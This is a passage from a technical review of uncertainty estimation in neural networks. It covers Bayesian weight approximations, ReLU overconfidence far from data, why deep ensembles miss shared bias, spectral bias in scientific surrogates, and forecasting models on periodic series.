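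The limit is slightly looser for the popular approximation that gives every weight an independent Gaussian distribution. If two points lie on opposite sides of the origin, the variance at any point closer to the origin than both is at most the sum of their variances. If the standard deviation is 0.05 at each of the two points, it can be at most about 0.07 at such a point. If the gap contains several cycles of a sine wave, the prediction can be wrong by about the wave's amplitude, and neither a different prior nor a better optimiser could make either band wide enough to cover that error.

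Exact inference avoids these limits because it allows correlations between weights. The function can vary in the gap and still fit the data only if the effects of changes in different weights cancel at the data points. In the noisy sine wave test in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, a Gaussian with correlated weights was enough to widen the uncertainty band in the gap, even though it treats the network as linear in small weight changes.

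Deeper networks do not have these limits. With two hidden layers and enough units, both approximations can match any continuous mean and any continuous variance over a bounded region. In the paper's tests, however, training did not find such solutions. At every depth tested, the standard deviation between two data clusters was often about a tenth of the value from exact inference in an infinitely wide network. Even when training started from a solution with a wide uncertainty band between the clusters, the band narrowed, so the training objective is at least partly responsible for the narrow bands.

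This had practical consequences on a ship-engine dataset with 14 inputs. Each method started with five examples and repeatedly added the example with the highest predicted variance, until it had added 50. The measure is the typical prediction error, scaled so that always predicting the average scores about 1.

| Method (one hidden layer) | Chosen by uncertainty | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inference, infinite width | 0.04 | 0.12 |
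| Independent Gaussian weights | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 |

Exact inference chose examples from every cluster in the data, but both approximations missed some clusters. Choosing examples by the approximations' uncertainty was much worse than choosing at random. The approximations did less harm in deeper networks, but the best improvement over random choice was only about 10%.

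These results appear to conflict with those of D'Angelo and Henning, who found that ReLU networks lacked uncertainty in some empty regions even when inference was not crudely approximated. On a dataset of two concentric rings, uncertainty was not reliably high at the centre or between the rings. The layout of the data probably explains the difference. Exact inference can widen a ReLU network's uncertainty band between two clusters, but the ReLU prior does not guarantee this for every gap.

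### Confident classifiers far from the data

Two better-known results on overconfident ReLU networks concern classification. A classifier turns its outputs into class probabilities, and its confidence is the highest probability. The slope of the outputs and the uncertainty in that slope affect both this confidence and the width of the uncertainty band around a predicted number, although the two measures are different.

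Hein and colleagues prove that an ordinary ReLU classifier assigns one class a probability approaching 1 far from its data. Along almost any direction from the origin, the network eventually becomes linear, so the difference between the outputs for two classes keeps growing. The theorem requires only that no two classes have identical slopes in any linear region, which is true of practically any trained network. Dividing all outputs by a constant, a standard way to reduce overconfidence, only moves the effect farther out. In networks with bell-shaped units, the outputs instead vanish far from the data, so the class probabilities become nearly equal. This is the right answer here, but the same vanishing outputs produced a misleadingly narrow band in regression.

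The theorem concerns inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not directly prove that image classifiers are overconfident on real images.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, reply that a Gaussian distribution over the weights keeps the confidence below 1. For two classes, let f be the mean output and v its variance. A standard approximation gives the confidence as

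1/(1 + exp(−|z|)), with z = f/√(1 + πv/8).

Far from the data, f grows linearly and v quadratically, so z approaches a constant. This still holds if only the last layer's weights have a distribution and the others are fixed, which takes much less computation.

The limit can still be close to 1. Confidence approaches 69% if the slope of f is half its standard deviation, 96% if it is twice its standard deviation, and 99.97% if it is five times. A wider prior on the weights lowers these figures but also lowers confidence near the data, where high confidence may be justified. The theorem covers only two classes, although the experiments suggest a similar benefit with more classes.

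Because this fix is incomplete, Kristiadi and colleagues add infinitely many evenly spread kinks. The variance then grows as the cube of the distance, so z shrinks towards zero and every class approaches the same probability. They add the extra variance after training, which leaves the mean outputs unchanged and barely changes the variance near the data. The guarantee applies far from the data, but not to unfamiliar inputs close to it.

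In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) add an extra class for unfamiliar inputs instead of using Bayesian methods. The output for this class grows with the square of the network's internal features, so it eventually exceeds the others. They also point out that networks with layer normalisation, which rescales each layer's values separately for every input, have bounded outputs and cannot reach arbitrarily high confidence. In regression, the band of such a network must therefore level off, even if its activation is ReLU.

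## Why ensemble members can agree and be wrong

A deep ensemble has no explicit prior. Its epistemic uncertainty includes only errors that differ from one network to the next.

### Noise, bias and variance

Suppose an observation at x is y = f(x) + noise, where f is the true function and the noise has variance σ². A trained network's prediction ŷ depends on the dataset and on the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Let m be the average prediction over all datasets of a given size and all seeds. The expected squared error on a new observation is then

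σ² + (f − m)² + Var(ŷ).

The terms are the noise, the squared bias and the variance. The cross terms are zero because the new noise has mean zero and is independent of the training, and ŷ − m has mean zero by definition.

An ensemble trained on one dataset measures only the variance due to the seeds, not the variance due to the choice of dataset. No method based on spread measures the bias.

The variance among the networks' predictions measures how much averaging them reduces the squared error, but it puts no limit on the error that remains. If three networks predict −0.1, 0 and 0.1 where the true value is 1, their variance is 0.007, but the squared error of their average is 1. The networks' average squared error is 1.007, and the variance always equals the difference between these two errors. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) uses the same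 identity for class probabilities.

Jiménez and colleagues divide the bias into approximation error, which occurs when no network of the chosen kind can match the true curve, and estimation bias, which comes from limited data and regularisation. Regularisation limits how strongly a network responds to its training data, which lowers the variance but raises the bias. The band therefore narrows as the average prediction moves away from the true curve. The effect is similar when the networks could represent a fast wave but none of them has learned it yet.

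A model with approximation error can also show no uncertainty. Cervera, Dätwyler and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression*, trained a Bayesian network on a problem with two possible outcomes, like a car that can steer left or right where a lane splits. The model assumed one bell curve of fixed width around its prediction. It learned the mean of the two outcomes correctly, and its epistemic uncertainty vanished among the training data. But a car that steered by the mean would crash between the lanes. Bayesian inference had found the best function the model allowed, but a single bell curve cannot correctly describe two separate outcomes.

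### How bias becomes noise

Many ensembles also learn a noise variance, and in the rising-frequency test it absorbed the error in the mean. The standard loss explains why. Suppose a network predicts a mean μ and a variance s at some input. A new observation differs from μ by σ² + (f − μ)² in expected squared terms, so the expected value of the standard loss is

½ log s + (σ² + (f − μ)²)/(2s).

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives

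s = σ² + (f − μ)².

This assumes that the variance output is flexible enough and that the mean has not memorised the training points. If the network passes through every noisy reading, its training error is zero, and s can shrink below the true noise.

Two common changes to training, training the mean alone for a warm-up period and using the β-NLL loss, don't remove the problem. Jiménez and colleagues note that both may improve the mean, but for any given error in the mean, the expected value of s stays the same.

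The rising-frequency test also included deep evidential regression, in which one network outputs the parameters of a distribution over means and variances. With 500 training points, its epistemic variance was 0.013, the same as the variance among the 200 networks trained for comparison. But its predictions were almost four times as far from the true curve as the average of those networks (0.168 against 0.044), and its noise estimate was off by 0.967 on average. An epistemic variance that matches the variance among trained networks therefore does not show that the prediction is accurate.

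### Error and spread at each frequency

For very wide networks, the bias and the spread can be calculated separately at each frequency. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, prove that with a small enough learning rate, such networks stay close to a model that is linear in its weights. Let y be the list of training values, f₀ the untrained network's outputs at the training inputs, and Θ the table of neural tangent kernel values for those inputs. With squared loss, the outputs after training for time t are

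fₜ = y + exp(−ηΘt)(f₀ − y).

In the limit of infinite width, all members of an ensemble have the same Θ and y, and only f₀ differs. If the training inputs lie evenly around a circle, the modes are sines and cosines. Let Aₖ be the target's amplitude in mode k. The untrained networks' amplitudes in that mode average zero, with a standard deviation of σₖ. Then

size of the mean error = Aₖ exp(−ηλₖt)

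spread among members = σₖ exp(−ηλₖt).

Training shrinks the error and the spread by the same factor, so their ratio, Aₖ/σₖ, is fixed before training starts. Neither longer training nor early stopping therefore makes the spread a better guide to the error.

The ratio of error to spread depends on how much of each frequency the untrained networks contain. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the covariance of the untrained outputs has a discontinuous third derivative. Its Fourier coefficients, which are the variances of the modes, therefore fall as 1/k⁴ at high frequencies, and σₖ falls as 1/k². If the target has equal amplitudes at frequencies 1 and 10, the ratio is 100 times as large at frequency 10 under this approximation. The exact coefficients give a factor of 78 if the constants c inside the units start at zero, and about 150 if they start with the same spread as the weights.

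Starting the constants at zero, a common choice, also leaves the untrained networks without odd frequencies from 3 upwards, so σ₃, σ₅ and so on are zero. Training changes the constants, which lets the networks learn a wave with three cycles. But until they have learned it, all infinitely wide members miss it by the same amount, and the spread at that frequency stays at zero throughout training.

Suppose the target has amplitude 1 at frequencies 1 and 10. Let σ₁ be 0.5, let σₖ and the eigenvalues both fall as 1/k², and let the error at frequency 1 take 100 steps to shrink to 5%.

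| Steps | Error, frequency 1 | Spread, frequency 1 | Error, frequency 10 | Spread, frequency 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.97 | 0.0049 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.0037 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00025 |

The error is always twice the spread at frequency 1 and 200 times the spread at frequency 10. The untrained networks also contain other frequencies, and what is left of these widens the band a little. After 1,000 steps, the total standard deviation is about 0.015, so a band of two standard deviations extends about 0.03 on either side of the average prediction and contains only about 3% of the true curve.

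These figures come from the linearised equations, not from measurements. The constant ratio requires evenly spaced inputs on a circle, because on uneven data the kernel mixes sines of different frequencies. It also applies only at the training points and assumes plain gradient descent on squared loss, so it doesn't cover Adam or networks that learn a noise variance.

At finite width, each member has its own kernel, and the kernel changes during training. Both effects can add disagreement that depends on the target. Lee and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of digits and found that the change in the kernel shrank at a rate between 1/√n and 1/n as the width n grew. They also found that the theory accurately described the variation among trained networks of finite width.

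The factor of 100 depends on the starting distribution. Smooth activations such as tanh should give a larger factor, because their untrained outputs contain even less high-frequency content. Fourier features and sine units with high starting frequencies raise σₖ and should make a missed fast wave more visible.

### Spread outside the data

The same equations apply to inputs without data. After complete training, a member's prediction at a new input x\* is

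f₀(x\*) + r(y − f₀),

where the list of weights r depends only on the kernel and the positions of the inputs. The training values y contribute the same amount, ry, to every member's prediction, so they cancel out of the spread. In this regime, an ensemble trained on a straight line and one trained on a sine wave at the same inputs disagree by exactly the same amount at every x.

The same holds for a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel. Fitting the kernel's settings lets the observed values somewhat affect the Gaussian process's band, but the infinitely wide ensemble has no such step.

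Suppose there is one noiseless reading and the untrained outputs have variance 1 everywhere. If the correlation between the untrained outputs at x\* and at the reading is 0.9, and the weight r is 0.8, the variance among trained members at x\* is

1 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.8² = 0.20,

compared with 0.19 for a Gaussian process with the same prior. With noiseless data, the ensemble's variance can never be lower than the Gaussian process's, because the Gaussian process uses the weights that make it as small as possible.

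Ensembles of this kind are therefore not overconfident by the standard of exact Bayesian inference with the same prior. Their uncertainty bands can still miss a wave, because untrained ReLU or tanh networks rarely resemble functions that keep oscillating. Lee and colleagues add that the result is an exact posterior when only the output layer trains, but is generally not the posterior of any probabilistic model when all the layers train.

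In *Stretched and measured neural predictions of complex network dynamics* (2023), ten networks trained on 50 points of cos 2x between −2 and 2 disagreed more outside that range. Very wide networks would have disagreed just as much if the 50 values had come from a straight line. The increase in disagreement depends on where the training points are and does not show that the networks failed to continue the cosine.

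### How much of the variance ensembles capture

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared how much classifiers disagree because of their seeds with how much they disagree because of their training data. They measured disagreement by mutual information, the average amount by which uncertainty about a label would fall if one knew the right model. To imitate new datasets, they gave the training examples random weights and trained an ensemble on each reweighted version. They used ten reweighted versions with ten networks each for three of the four tasks, and four versions with four networks each for ImageNet.

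| Task | Data part, relative to seed part | Ordinary ensemble, relative to seed part |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| News topics | 0.42 | 0.88 |

These figures are slopes of fitted lines, so they show only typical sizes. Together they suggest that an ordinary ensemble captures about 54% to 78% of the total. It also ranked inputs in nearly the same order as the seed part, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.96.

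This is more favourable than the result for Jiménez's sine-like curve, where the ensemble's variance was a sixth to a third of the comparison value. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so their figures are not directly comparable, but both found that seeds contribute more than the choice of data.

Neither part includes bias. Jain and Bates prove that their estimate approaches the Bayesian value as the data grow, assuming some setting of the weights reproduces the true label probabilities exactly. They acknowledge that this assumption is doubtful for deep networks. Their conclusion that ensembles capture most of the epistemic uncertainty therefore means only that ensembles capture most of the variance.

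They also suggest that enlarging an ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data. That is reasonable for the part of the uncertainty that comes from random seeds, because averaging M independent members divides its variance by M, but averaging doesn't remove an error that all the members share.

### Uncertainty collapse

Disagreement among ensemble members shows how much a single member varies, not how much their average varies, because averaging reduces variance. Kirsch (2025), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, demonstrates this by treating whole ensembles as the members of a larger one. Kirsch trained ten groups of tanh networks to fit sin(x) from four noisy points between −5 and 5. As the groups grew from one network to 64, the disagreement between their average predictions fell towards zero, even far from the data. The groups still had only four training points,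 which are not enough to determine a sine wave.

For explicit ensembles this is arithmetic, since the variance between groups of 64 is 1/64 of the variance between single networks. More surprisingly, something similar happens when the individual networks get wider. Reproducing an experiment by Fellaji and Pennerath, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits at several widths. Between the narrowest networks and the widest, which were 128 times as wide, average disagreement fell from 0.040 to 0.010 on test digits and from 0.228 to 0.110 on pictures of clothing, which were not in the training data. Accuracy on the digits was about the same, at 98.0% and 98.5%.

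Disagreement among the wide networks separated clothing from digits slightly better than before, with the AUROC rising from 0.824 to 0.848, but it was lower for all inputs. A threshold set on narrow networks would therefore let more unfamiliar inputs through on wide ones. This pattern may not hold for harder images. Fellaji and Pennerath found that detection got significantly worse with width when they trained on CIFAR-10.

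Kirsch's proposed explanation is implicit ensembling, in which a wide network averages over many internal subnetworks. To test this, Kirsch looked for ten subnetworks inside one wide network by switching off different sets of weights. The subnetworks disagreed more than a full ensemble of wide networks on the digits (0.015 versus 0.010) but less on the clothing (0.086 versus 0.114). The search selected subnetworks that differed from one another, so some disagreement was expected even if the wide network doesn't normally average over subnetworks. Kirsch says the results are consistent with the hypothesis but don't prove it.

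One supporting argument conflicts with the theory of wide networks. Kirsch writes that infinitely wide members converge to the same function whatever their starting weights, so their disagreement vanishes. The equations of Lee and colleagues imply agreement only at the training points. The members share a kernel but have different outputs before training, and some of that difference generally remains at other inputs.

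Differences between the members' kernels vanish as the networks get wider, which would reduce the disagreement to a limit above zero. The measurements on clothing look more like this pattern. At 32, 64 and 128 times the original width, the disagreement was 0.110, 0.114 and 0.110, with no further decline. This evidence is only suggestive, because the networks were classifiers and the equations above assume squared loss.

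Abe and colleagues question whether disagreement adds much information even when it rises on unfamiliar data. The total uncertainty of an ensemble of classifiers is the disagreement among its members plus their average individual uncertainty. In tests of ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, members disagreed more on altered images than on familiar ones. But when the researchers compared images on which the individual members were equally unsure, the difference shrank to a few percentage points or was not statistically significant. Larger single networks gave benefits similar to those of ensembles.

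The altered images mostly showed the same classes as the training data, so the result is weak evidence about inputs far outside the training range. It also doesn't apply directly to regression. A single network trained on squared error with no variance output gives no estimate of its uncertainty, so disagreement between ensemble members is the only signal of it.

### Varied architectures

Members with different activations or sizes should share fewer errors. Outside the data, a ReLU network continues in a straight line and a tanh network levels off, so a mixed ensemble disagrees strongly far from the data. Nearer the data, the disagreement may be too small for the uncertainty band to contain the true value. For example, the idealised ReLU network that fits sin(x) up to x = 5 predicts −0.07 half a period later, while a tanh network that levels off at x = 5 stays at −0.96. A band of two standard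 deviations around their average runs from about −1.4 to 0.4, but the true value is 0.96. A full period past the data, the band is wide enough to contain the whole wave, though neither network reproduces the oscillation.

Within the range of the training data, varying the ensemble members helps only if some of them lack the shared bias. For example, a network with Hat activations should learn a fast wave long before the ReLU members do, and disagree with them until they catch up. But someone who has such a network could also use it to make the prediction. Abe and colleagues report that their finding about disagreement also holds for ensembles of mixed architectures, though again only for classifiers.

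### Randomised priors

Regularisation usually pulls every member's weights towards zero, which makes the members more alike. Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, instead pull each member towards its own set of weights, drawn at random from a prior distribution. The resulting ensemble approximates Bayesian inference, so its uncertainty band outside the training data depends on that prior.

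A related method adds a fixed, untrained random function to each member's output. In the linearised equations, this raises σₖ at the frequencies in those functions. If they contain frequency 10 with a standard deviation of about 0.7, the spread is about right for a wave of amplitude 1 with an unknown phase. The spread shrinks at the same rate as the error during training, so the band remains realistic even if training stops early.

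This would correct the cause of the mismatch, but it requires a rough idea of which frequencies to expect and their amplitudes. If the prior contains a frequency that the target lacks, the uncertainty band stays too wide until training removes that frequency from the ensemble members.

### Predicting the error directly

Another approach trains a second model to predict the first model's error on held-out data. Jiménez and colleagues write that such methods are robust to bias but require training and maintaining a second model. To get the epistemic part of the predicted error, the user must also subtract an estimate of the noise.

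The second model can succeed even if it also learns slow variation first. Suppose the first model predicts zero throughout a wave sin(ωx). Its squared error is

½ − ½ cos(2ωx).

The second model will learn the fast term slowly because that term has twice the wave's frequency, but the constant ½ is the easiest part to learn. The model can therefore flag the whole region as badly fitted without learning where the peaks are.

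The method needs true values in the region where it predicts errors. There are no held-out points outside the training range, so the second model has to extrapolate. A ReLU network would extend the predicted error in a straight line from the edge of the data, where it may be close to zero.

### Distance from the data

Distance measures flag inputs that are unlike the training data, often by comparing the network's internal representations instead of the raw inputs. They don't rely on disagreement between networks, so they can flag a gap or the end of the data even when every network makes the same prediction there. However, Jiménez and colleagues point out that these measures do not account for systematic bias. If a network misses a fast wave among densely spaced training points, the inputs there are still close to the data, so a distance measure would not flag the error.

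Distance from the training data also doesn't determine the size of the error by itself. Ten periods past the data, a network with the correct period built in may still be accurate, while one that continues in a straight line is far off. Turning distance into an uncertainty band requires observed errors at similar distances.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction calculates the width of a band from observed errors. In the simplest version, the user sets aside n calibration points, computes the trained model's absolute error at each, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For a 95% band, the half-width is the error at position 0.95(n + 1), rounded up. With 19 points, the half-width is the largest error.

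The guarantee assumes that the calibration points and the new point are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source meet this condition. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 errors, so it falls within the band at least 95% of the time. This argument does not depend on how the model works, so the guarantee holds for biased models as well as good ones, at any sample size large enough for that position to exist.

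This is the only one of these remedies with a coverage guarantee that doesn't depend on the model being right. If a network predicts zero throughout a wave of amplitude 1, the calibration errors are large, and the band extends about 1 on either side. The band reflects the size of the error but gives no information about the wave. As Jiménez and colleagues note, the method does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, so a user can't tell from a wide band whether more data would help.

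The coverage is also an average over all inputs. Suppose a network is within 0.05 of the true curve on 97% of the data and predicts zero through a wave of amplitude 1 on the other 3%. The band's half-width will then usually be 0.05 or less, so the band meets its 95% target overall but contains only about 3% of the wave. Calibrating each region separately would fix this if the user knows which regions to separate and has enough points in each.

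The exchangeability condition fails outside the training range. Calibration points from between −5 and 5 would give the idealised ReLU network a band of nearly zero width, but its error is 1.03 just half a period past the data. More calibration points from the same range would not help.

With a long record, the user can match the forecast conditions more closely by training on an early stretch, measuring the errors one cycle ahead, and repeating this from later starting points. Because these errors come from real extrapolation, a band built from them reflects the network's failure to continue the wave. The band applies only to forecasts about one cycle ahead, and only approximately, because successive stretches are not independent. It also requires the wave to keep behaving as it did in the record.

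## Evidence from larger models and scientific applications

In the one-dimensional experiments, researchers usually knew the true function and could compare it with the network's output. They rarely know the true function for photographs, turbulent flows or electricity prices. A single input can also contain thousands of numbers, and a network can lose fine detail for reasons other than spectral bias.

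### Image classifiers

Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, extended Rahaman's noise test from two digit classes to the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They shifted each training label partway towards equal probability for all ten classes, by an amount that followed a sine wave in the length of the image vector. A network that has learned this wave predicts the shifted labels of new images better than the original ones, so the gap between its losses on the two sets of labels shows how much of the wave it has learned.

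The networks learned low-frequency waves almost immediately but did not learn the highest-frequency ones within 250 epochs. One network took about 150 epochs to start fitting a wave of intermediate frequency. This is good evidence that modern classifiers fit high frequencies slowly, although the wave was artificial.

Wider networks learned a given wave more easily. This is compatible with Duraisamy's statement that width preserves the rate at which the eigenvalues fall, because the comparison used only one frequency. Extra width could speed up learning at every frequency equally, which would leave the relative delay between frequencies unchanged.

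In a second measurement, which needed no artificial noise, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues blended pairs of test images in small steps and calculated how rapidly the network's outputs varied along the way. During training on CIFAR-10, the outputs came to vary faster between images of different classes and more slowly between images of the same class. This difference was larger in more accurate models. Training can therefore remove variation where the correct answer is constant, rather than adding high frequencies everywhere. On ImageNet, variation within classes fell in some architectures and rose in others. Because the blended images lie between real photographs, this measurement is closer to a test of how networks interpolate than of how they fit data.

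The CIFAR-10 networks also learned label noise more readily when it depended on coarse patterns in the image than on fine ones. The paper lists several possible reasons. Natural photographs vary more in their coarse patterns, so the data cover those directions more densely. Fine patterns also have smaller amplitudes, and convolutional architectures may favour coarse patterns whatever the data. The experiment cannot separate these effects, and it did not measure extrapolation or uncertainty.

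### Why physical surrogates lose fine structure

A neural surrogate is a network that replaces a slow numerical simulation. Duraisamy argues that surrogates systematically lose fine structure in problems where large and small scales interact, and that wider networks and more data cannot fully solve this. According to this argument, more examples cannot produce a useful gradient for a mode whose eigenvalue is practically zero. If learning time grows with the square of the frequency, then in a turbulent flow whose smallest structures are 10,000 times smaller than its largest, the smallest structures would take 100 million times as long to learn as the largest.

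The argument is strongest for networks whose input is a position, like the one whose eigenvalues Duraisamy measured. Many surrogates instead take a whole field, such as the velocity at every grid point, and output the field at the next time step. Copying the field unchanged preserves every detail and is a very simple function for such a network. We therefore can't infer from the eigenvalue result how much fine structure these surrogates must lose.

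Missing information can also make predictions too smooth. Suppose a surrogate receives a coarse version of a flow, and the true flow contains a small wave of amplitude 1 whose phase can't be determined from the coarse version. If every phase is equally likely, predicting zero gives a mean squared error of 0.5, while guessing a phase gives 1 on average. A perfectly trained network would therefore leave the wave out, and neither longer training nor Fourier features would restore it. A generative model can add realistic small waves by sampling from the possibilities, but it can't recover the true one.

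Errors also accumulate when a surrogate uses its own predictions as inputs. Duraisamy trained a Fourier neural operator on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard chaotic test problem. This type of network processes fields through a limited number of Fourier modes. The table gives the relative error in each frequency band's energy, averaged over the forecast, for three test runs.

| Spatial frequency | Relative energy error |
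|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.20 to 0.53 |
| 6–15 | 0.07 to 0.28 |
| 16–31 | 0.38 to 1.07 |
| 32–47 | 0.40 to 1.28 |
| 48–63 | 2,500 to 8,400 |
| 64–95 | 38 million to 145 million |
| 96–128 | 86 million to 190 million |

If a band were missing entirely, its error would be at most 1, so the enormous values mean that the surrogate had too much energy at high frequencies. The true energy there is close to zero, so even a small surplus gives a huge relative error. This surplus is the opposite of the smoothing that missing information causes, but it is still compatible with spectral bias, because training is also slow to remove unwanted high-frequency waves.

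In a chaotic system, nearby states move apart at a characteristic rate. The surrogates' errors typically grew a few times faster than that, so chaos alone does not explain their growth. Duraisamy attributes the excess to the model, the discretisation or both.

Some applications are much less sensitive to these problems, such as weather forecasting, which Duraisamy calls a favourable case and a real success for neural surrogates. The usual training data, a reconstruction of past weather called ERA5, are already smooth at a resolution of 25 km, and the standard error measure gives most weight to large-scale patterns. A small initial error also doubles only about three to five times during a ten-day forecast. By contrast, a practical operating period for a rotating detonation engine lasts roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times as long as the characteristic time over which errors grow, and small-scale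 chemistry helps determine whether the engine remains stable.

These experiments concern slow fitting and repeated prediction, and they include no uncertainty bands. The physics-informed ensemble was overconfident in the earlier wave equation test, but that result doesn't show how field-to-field surrogates would behave.

### A loss that weights frequency bands

Chakraborty, Mohan and Maulik (2025), in *Binned Spectral Power Loss for Improved Prediction of Chaotic Systems*, changed the loss and left the network alone. They divide the spatial frequencies into bands and add a penalty for each band's energy error:

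(1 − (predicted energy + ε)/(true energy + ε))².

Because the penalty uses a ratio, losing a weak band increases it about as much as losing a strong one, unless the band's energy is well below the constant ε. The loss still includes the usual squared error because energy does not measure phase.

On a version of Rahaman's ten-sine target, the new loss cut the final squared error from 0.202 to 0.018. With a penalty weight of 0.1 the error did not improve, and with a weight of 10 it was 0.081. The paper's claim that the loss was better by an order of magnitude at every weight is therefore too strong.

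The second test used the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation with an LSTM, the recurrent architecture from the earlier wave benchmark.

| Loss | Forecast error | Relative error of the energy spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error only | 0.211 | 2,283 |
| Added band penalty, ε = 10⁻⁶ | 0.131 | 1,081 |
| Added band penalty, ε = 10⁻⁸ | 0.139 | 79 |
| Added band penalty, ε = 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.146 | 1.6 |
| Added band penalty, ε = 0 | 0.163 | 0.36 |

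The best forecast and the best spectrum came from different settings. The evidence for a better spectrum is much stronger than the evidence for a better forecast, because the forecast errors varied so much that the ranges for different settings overlap.

For two-dimensional turbulence, the penalty kept the energy spectrum close to the true spectrum for 900 steps but did not significantly improve the correlation with the true flow. It restored a realistic amount of fine structure, but not in the right places. This is consistent with Duraisamy's argument that no training method can recover details that the inputs do not determine.

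The results on network size are less clear. In three-dimensional turbulence, a network with 90 million parameters showed little spectral bias even without the penalty, which Chakraborty and colleagues attribute to its size. But their network for the flow over an aircraft wing also came close to the true spectrum without the penalty, with only 0.6 million parameters, so the problem and the architecture evidently matter too. Both networks were U-Nets, which have connections that carry fine detail directly from the input towards the output, and this may partly explain the results.

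The success of the penalty also doesn't prove that spectral bias caused the original errors. In idealised turbulence, energy falls with frequency k as k^(−5/3), so a frequency 100 times higher has about 2,000 times less energy. A network with limited capacity could neglect high frequencies because they contribute so little to the squared error. Rahaman ruled out this explanation for sines by giving the higher frequencies larger amplitudes, but researchers can't set the amplitudes in natural flows.

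Several causes can therefore produce the same poor spectrum, and changing one thing at a time would help to tell them apart.

| Possible cause | Change that should help |
|---|---|
| Spectral bias | Longer training, or inputs and activations that speed up fast modes |
| Small contribution to the loss | Greater weight on weak bands |
| Missing information | More detailed inputs |
| Accumulated error | Shorter forecasts, or regular corrections from a numerical solver |
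| Frequency limit in the architecture | A higher limit |

Even these tests can be ambiguous. Greater weight on weak bands, for example, can help against both of the first two causes.

### Forecasting models and periodic series

A time-series foundation model is a network that is pretrained on many series and can forecast a new one without further training. It receives recent values, called the context, and may have learned from other series that patterns repeat. The earlier finding that standard networks cannot continue a wave when given only the position x therefore doesn't apply directly. TimesFM, for instance, continued sin(x) fairly well in the comparison with a polynomial.

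*Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models on Noisy Periodic Time Series* (Datta Gupta, 2025) tested several time series foundation models on 10,080 noisy sums of sine waves. Each model received 512 values and predicted the next 64. In half of the series, every frequency was a multiple of one base frequency, and in the other half the frequencies were unrelated. The table gives the median squared errors.

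| Method | Multiples of one frequency | Unrelated frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Linear autoregression | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| Chronos (base) | 2.18 | 14.55 |
| TimesFM | 12.99 | 19.80 |
| Fourier method | 15.44 | 19.62 |
| Moirai (base) | 21.09 | 27.83 |
| Lag-Llama | 21.13 | 27.61 |

Linear autoregression predicts each value as a weighted sum of earlier ones. It suits this task unusually well, because any sine wave with angular frequency ω satisfies

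x(t) = 2 cos(ω) x(t − 1) − x(t − 2),

and a noiseless sum of 20 sines needs only 40 earlier values.

With unrelated frequencies, the whole pattern could take far longer than 512 steps to repeat, so the context often did not contain a full repetition. Autoregression still predicted these series well from the same values, so the data were sufficient and the foundation models failed to use them. Their errors also grew with fewer points per cycle, which could reflect a bias against high frequencies or a lack of similar series in pretraining.

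### Patch size

In *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) isolated one possible architectural cause. Many forecasting models group consecutive values into patches and process each patch as one unit. Yu and colleagues compared two versions of the Chronos-Bolt model, one with patches of 16 values and one with single values. On sin(8t) + sin(117t), the version with large patches lost the fast wave, while the single-value version kept much more of it.

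The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, a network's first layers map patches with different frequencies to nearly perpendicular directions. The theorem doesn't determine which frequencies the model will favour. In the trained model, the attention mechanism, which controls how strongly parts of the context influence one another, responded much more to low-frequency patches. Their explanation is that low-frequency components carry most of the regular structure in many time series, so the model learns to rely on them. If so, the bias comes partly from the pretraining data.

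Frequency isn't the only factor. The same large-patch model forecast sin(8t) + sin(128t) much better than sin(8t) + sin(117t), even though 128 is the higher frequency. At 128, the fast wave completes exactly 16 cycles in each slow cycle, so it looks the same every time the slow wave repeats. At 117, it completes 14.625. If the model copied the previous slow cycle in that case, the fast wave would be 0.375 of a cycle out of step, and the error would have an amplitude of 1.85, which is worse than leaving the fast wave out. The binary-digit encoding had a similar advantage when the number of cycles suited copying.

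Yu and colleagues call this effect frequency bias, but they measured which frequencies remain in a trained model's forecasts, while the original claim about slow fitting concerns the order in which a model learns frequencies. Smaller patches are not always better, since large patches made the model less sensitive to noise and worked better when a sine wave contained many outliers.

The training loss can smooth forecasts too. When a series jumped at random between 0 and 1, TimesFM, which is trained on squared error, predicted values near the average. Chronos, which is trained to predict probabilities for discrete values, usually predicted one of the two levels. TimesFM averages because the next value is uncertain, as a surrogate does when it is missing information.

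### Do the forecast intervals contain the true values?

Datta Gupta reports forecast errors but not interval coverage. The available coverage figures come from general collections of time series. Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested five foundation models and found that they were better calibrated than two baselines and not systematically over- or underconfident.

*From Tables to Time* (2025) compares models on 81 forecasting tasks. It measures the average difference between each stated quantile level and the share of true values below that quantile, for levels from 10% to 90%.

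| Model | Average coverage error |
|---|---|
| TiRex | 0.048 |
| Toto | 0.064 |
| TabPFN-TS | 0.066 |
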